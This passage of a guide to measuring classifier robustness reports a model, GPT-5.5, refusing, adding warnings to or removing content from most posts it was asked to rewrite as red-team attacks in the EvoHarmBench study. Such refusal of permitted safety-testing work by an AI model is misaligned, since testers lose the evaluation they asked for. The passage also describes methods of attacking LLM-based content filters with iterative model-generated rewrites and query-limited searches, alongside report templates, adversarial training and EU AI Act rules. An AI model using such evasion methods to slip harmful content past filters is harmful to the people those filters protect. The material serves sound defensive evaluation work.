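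When the search had access only to the decisions, not the probabilities, it succeeded on 4 requests against Jev and 14 against the other classifier. Chance would produce that gap only about 2% of the time. The gap still isn't good evidence that Jev is more robust, because most of the changes available to the search came from earlier attacks on language models. Changes designed for Jev might fool it more often.

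The search took about 200 seconds against Jev (and cost five cents) and about 1,600 seconds against GPT-6 Astra, because Jev answers faster. An attacker could therefore try about eight times as many changes on Jev in the same time. A test that gives every system the same number of queries doesn't account for this difference in speed.

### How the attack generator changes the score

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker improve over 12 rounds. The attack starts from 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on real platforms until users reported them. A language model rewrites groups of similar posts and revises its approach based on which rewrites the filter blocks. A rewrite succeeds if the filter passes it and the language model rates the harmful intent as still recognisable.

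Seven leading language models, used as filters, missed an average of 38.4% of the original posts. After 12 rounds of attacks, the average attack success rate was 80.3%, counting posts that the filters missed from the start, which the usual attack success rate excludes. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

Jian and colleagues then kept one filter, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the model that generated the attacks.

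| Model generating the attacks | Harmful posts that got through |
|---|---|
| None (original posts) | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |

Every test used the same filter. Fewer harmful posts got through with GPT-5.5 as the attacker than with no attack, while posts altered by Qwen3-32B got through only slightly more often than the originals. GPT-5.5 refused, added warnings or removed the harmful content for 79.49% of the posts. Of the remaining 20.51%, about three in five got through with their intent intact. GPT-5.5's low score therefore mostly reflects how often it refused or softened the posts.

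A tester can prevent part of this error by counting a post as missed if either the original or any valid rewrite gets through. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro could then not fall below 37.1%. The tester should also try several generators and report how often each refused.

The model that generated the attacks also judged whether they kept their intent, so some of the differences may come from stricter or looser judging. Human annotators checked 438 rewrites that had passed a filter. They found harmful intent in 83.8% of those the judge had accepted, and also in 128 of the 166 it had rejected. Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rates are a conservative lower bound, but this isn't certain. If people confirmed 83.8% of the successes behind the 80.3% average, the confirmed successes would cover about 67% of all posts. The true rate would exceed 80.3% only if the judge had wrongly rejected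 enough other rewrites to make up the difference.

Human checks can also reveal failures that automatic ones miss. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) report attacks in which people told to look for harmful content recognised it more than 86% of the time, while the filters detected less than 1%.

### What a test report should state

A report on a filter should begin with the full test specification, like the one for the spam filter above, and then give the information below. The example entries describe an imaginary phishing filter.

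| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Version, test date, threshold and what happens to uncertain messages | Version 4.2, tested in October; blocks at 0.70; no human review |
| Starting messages | Source, number and method of selection | 500 phishing emails, drawn at random from all those identified in September |
| Attacks | General families, the program or model that generated them, and how often it failed to produce an attack | Two families of rewording; two language models, which refused 3% and 11% of emails |
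| Attacker's effort | Feedback from the filter, queries and time | Saw only the decision; up to 50 queries per email; six hours in total |
| Success | Which decisions count, and who checked the altered messages | Email delivered; two people agreed that it was still phishing |
| Detection | Counts before and after the attack, with intervals | 440 of 500 before (85% to 91%); 310 of 500 after (58% to 66%) |
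| Changes without an attack | Caught messages that got through when resent unaltered, with the same number of tries | 9 of 440 |
| False alarms | Rate at the same threshold, for ordinary and borderline messages separately | 30 of 2,000 ordinary emails; 36 of 200 borderline ones |
| Not covered | Languages, message types and attack families outside the test | English text only; no images or attachments |

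If a filter is used for several tasks, the report should give these results separately for each one. An average of Jev's results on chatbot requests and phishing would not describe the results on either task.

An operator can describe the attacks by family in the public report and share the altered messages only with authorised testers who need to repeat the test.

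## Using a score to choose, harden and approve a classifier

An operator who has a test report still has to decide whether to use the filter, improve it or buy a different one. To decide, the operator needs to compare filters under the same conditions and know how good a score has to be.

### Comparing two filters fairly

Suppose a company is choosing between two phishing filters, C and D. It should first replace the vendors' default thresholds with ones that give both filters the same false alarm rate on a set of ordinary emails. It should then test both filters on a separate set of recent emails that neither developer has seen.

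The tester should also attack both filters with the same program and the same budget, but run a separate search against each one. If the tester alters emails until they get past filter C and then sends those emails to filter D, D has an unfair advantage because nobody has searched for its weaknesses. The invented figures below show how much these choices can matter.

| Test | Filter C catches | Filter D catches |
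|---|---|---|
| Default thresholds (false alarms: C 4%, D 1%), separate searches | 62% | 55% |
| Both at 1% false alarms, emails altered to fool C | 48% | 70% |
| Both at 1% false alarms, separate searches | 48% | 55% |

Filter C does better than D at the default thresholds only because it is stricter, and it blocks four times as many ordinary emails. The second test exaggerates D's lead. The third test is the fair comparison, and D leads by 7 points. With only 200 test emails, a lead of that size could still be due to chance.

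### Setting a pass mark

Filter D may be the better of the two and still not be good enough. A pass mark should reflect how much harm a missed message does and how hard attackers are likely to try. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm (reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

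The test's query limit should depend on how much effort an attacker is likely to make. Suppose a delivered phishing email earns a criminal €2 on average, and the criminal needs a new €0.50 account after every five blocked messages. Each query then costs about €0.10, so more than 20 would cost more than the email earns. The test should therefore allow at least 20 queries per email. Someone who wants to break into one particular company might spend far more, so a second test with a higher limit is sensible.

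The harm determines the score the filter needs. Suppose the company receives 1,000 phishing emails a month, and one delivered email in 50 leads to a stolen password that costs €1,000 to deal with. Each miss then costs €20 on average. If the company can accept losses of €3,000 a month, the filter may miss 150 emails:

lowest acceptable detection = 1 − 3,000 / (1,000 × 20) = 85%

The measured score should be higher than the required 85% to allow for chance. In a test with 500 emails, the filter would have to catch at least 441 (88.2%) for the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval to reach 85%. The company may want a further margin in case real attackers find a better attack than the tester did.

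This calculation assumes that every sender adapts to the filter. If only 30% do, and the filter catches 95% of unaltered emails and 60% of altered ones, it catches 84.5% overall, just short of the target.

The pass mark depends heavily on the cost of a miss. At €200 per miss, the filter would have to catch 98.5% of the phishing emails, and the company would probably need other safeguards. If the messages were advertisements that each wasted €0.10 of a reader's time, missing all 1,000 would cost only €100, and false alarms would matter more. At €20 per miss, a stricter threshold might catch another 50 phishing emails a month, saving €1,000, but block another 2,000 ordinary emails. The stricter threshold would be worthwhile only if each false alarm cost less than €0.50.

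### Adversarial training

If a filter misses the pass mark, its developer can try adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues described this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over permitted x′ of loss(θ, x′, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training input, y for its true label and x′ for an altered version of x within the budget. The attacker solves the maximum inside the brackets by finding the x′ that does the most damage, and the developer solves the minimum by finding weights that keep this worst-case damage low.

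Nobody can solve the attacker's part exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack such as PGD:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Run a few steps of PGD on each one against the current network.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples, keeping their correct labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, running the attack again because the weights have changed.

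With seven PGD steps, each batch takes eight forward and backward passes instead of one, so training takes about eight times as long. Training on text can take even longer if the attack has to try many replacements for each message. Methods that use the gradient to pick a single replacement, like the retraining on single-word changes, avoid most of that extra time.

Adversarial training can also reduce clean accuracy. Suppose a spam filter can classify 90% of emails correctly from the wording of the offer, which spammers can't change without losing the offer, and 98% from incidental words, which they can change freely. Ordinary training makes the filter rely on the incidental words, so it fails under attack. With adversarial training, it relies on the wording of the offer instead, which lowers clean accuracy by 8 points.

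Researchers disagree about whether making a network more robust must make it less accurate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) cites several studies in which more robust networks were less accurate, and others in which researchers argue that a network can be both robust and accurate.

The table shows selected CIFAR-10 results from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026, when its newest entries dated from 2024. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

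| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Leader in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The network from Mądry and colleagues is almost 8 points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one, while the 2026 leader is about 1 point less accurate. But the leader is a much larger network and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. An ordinary network of that size, trained with the same extra images, would probably also be more accurate, so making a network robust likely lowers its accuracy on unaltered images by more than 1 point. MixedNUTS is more accurate on these images than the ordinary network, but it combines two networks.

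Progress has also slowed. Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points between the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues and the late-2020 leader in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, then by less than 8 points over the next four years. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the RobustBench leader has only 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy.

### Retesting a hardened model

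Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the attack used in training, but a different attack may still succeed. Mądry and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained on single-step examples withstood single-step attacks but classified no images correctly under PGD. An attack with a larger budget than the one used in training can also succeed. Durgule's network trained on changes of up to 0.1 lost most of its accuracy when attacked with changes of up to 0.2.

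A developer who trains a spam filter on synonym replacements should therefore test it with misspellings, added text and complete rewording, using messages left out of training. If the developer then retrains the filter on whatever got through, the next test needs new attacks and new messages.

Defences added after training need retesting too. MeanSparse, for example, adds an operation to networks that have already had adversarial training. The two RobustBench leaderboards list three networks both with and without it.

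| Original network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack only | With MeanSparse, after an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to improve each network by 1 to 2 points, which would have put it first on both leaderboards. An adaptive attack, which computed the gradient using an approximation of the operation MeanSparse adds, reduced each score to slightly below that of the original network.

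### Making attacks more expensive

An operator can also discourage attackers without changing the classifier. The classifier's score for a given budget stays the same, but attackers may no longer think an attack with that budget is worth the effort.

Limiting queries is one way to do this. In the phishing example, the criminal needed a new account after every five blocked messages and could afford 20 tries. If the email provider closed accounts after two blocked messages, each try would cost €0.25 and the criminal could afford only eight. Such limits are less effective against attackers who prepare their messages on a substitute model and use the real filter only for the last few tries.

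Human review helps if a filter holds uncertain messages until someone has checked them. The commercial phishing detector described at the start didn't do this with its uncertain pages. Reviewers' time is also limited. If the filter sends 2% of 50,000 monthly emails to review and each takes three minutes, reviewers need 50 hours a month. Attackers can lengthen the queue by sending more borderline messages.

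Operators can also use several filters in a row. If two filters each miss 20% of altered emails and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both, but if the same changes fool both filters, 20% still get through. An attacker can search for a version of an email that passes both, so the tester should attack the whole system as well as each filter.

### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to protect high-risk AI systems against adversarial examples where appropriate, but sets no minimum score. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or decide on university admissions. An ordinary spam filter would usually not count as high-risk.

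The article calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues explain that "robustness" in the Act refers to accidental errors and faults, while protection from deliberate attacks comes under "cybersecurity". Under the Act, an adversarial robustness score is therefore mainly evidence about cybersecurity.

What is appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The Act allows some risk to remain, as long as it is acceptable. The Act also applies to the whole system, so a good score for the model is not enough. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and then combine the results. But the example with two filters shows that separate scores aren't enough to calculate how well the components work together.

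Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle, but doesn't define "consistent". Nolte and colleagues suggest that performance could count as consistent if the robustness score varies little over time. A provider would have to repeat the test, especially after updates, to measure this variation.

These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, they were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 August 2026. The amended *Article 113* moves that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Commission may limit some of the duties for these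 products if the existing rules give equal protection.

The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish them by 30 April 2025. The standards matter because the Act leaves the technical details to them, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

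CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on attacks against AI systems, *prEN 18282*, includes clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. It states that it can't guarantee protection against every attack, and it lets providers use alternative measures if they justify them. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which might exclude a completely rewritten phishing email, but its broader definition of model evasion would cover one.

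CEN-CENELEC opened the draft to public comment in May 2026, and the comment period in Lithuania ended on 14 July. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027. Until then, the draft may change, and following it doesn't give providers the presumption of compliance.

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess it. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to assess robustness with formal methods, which include proofs like those behind certified robustness, but leaves the pass mark to the user.

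### Whether to publish a single score

The main argument for a single published score is that it lets people compare methods. When RobustBench began, there were already more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and it was unclear which methods worked. The organisers chose one standard test because adaptive attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised. They restricted the types of model they accepted to make the test more reliable.

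A standard score also makes developers more accountable. Customers can see whether a new version is worse than the last, and developers can't choose whichever measure makes their product look best. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some accuracy measures than others. They describe the common practice of measuring robustness by how far accuracy falls under attack. Like the attack success rate, this measure can favour a classifier that was less accurate to begin with.

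The main argument against a single score is that developers may optimise for the test. *RobustBench* acknowledges that new defences could adapt too closely to AutoAttack, and invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks. The MeanSparse results show why this risk matters, even if the method's developers did not intend to exploit the test.

A single score can also give false assurance. A RobustBench score measures robustness to small pixel changes in small photographs, so it isn't evidence about a phishing filter. Even a score for the right kind of system can mislead if it comes from a different task, as Jev's results on chatbot requests and phishing showed.

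Published scores are therefore most useful for making a shortlist and for tracking one product over time. Before approving a filter, the operator should test it on its own messages, using some attacks the developer hasn't seen, and apply the pass mark to that result. In later tests, the operator can reuse some attacks to keep the scores comparable and replace the others.
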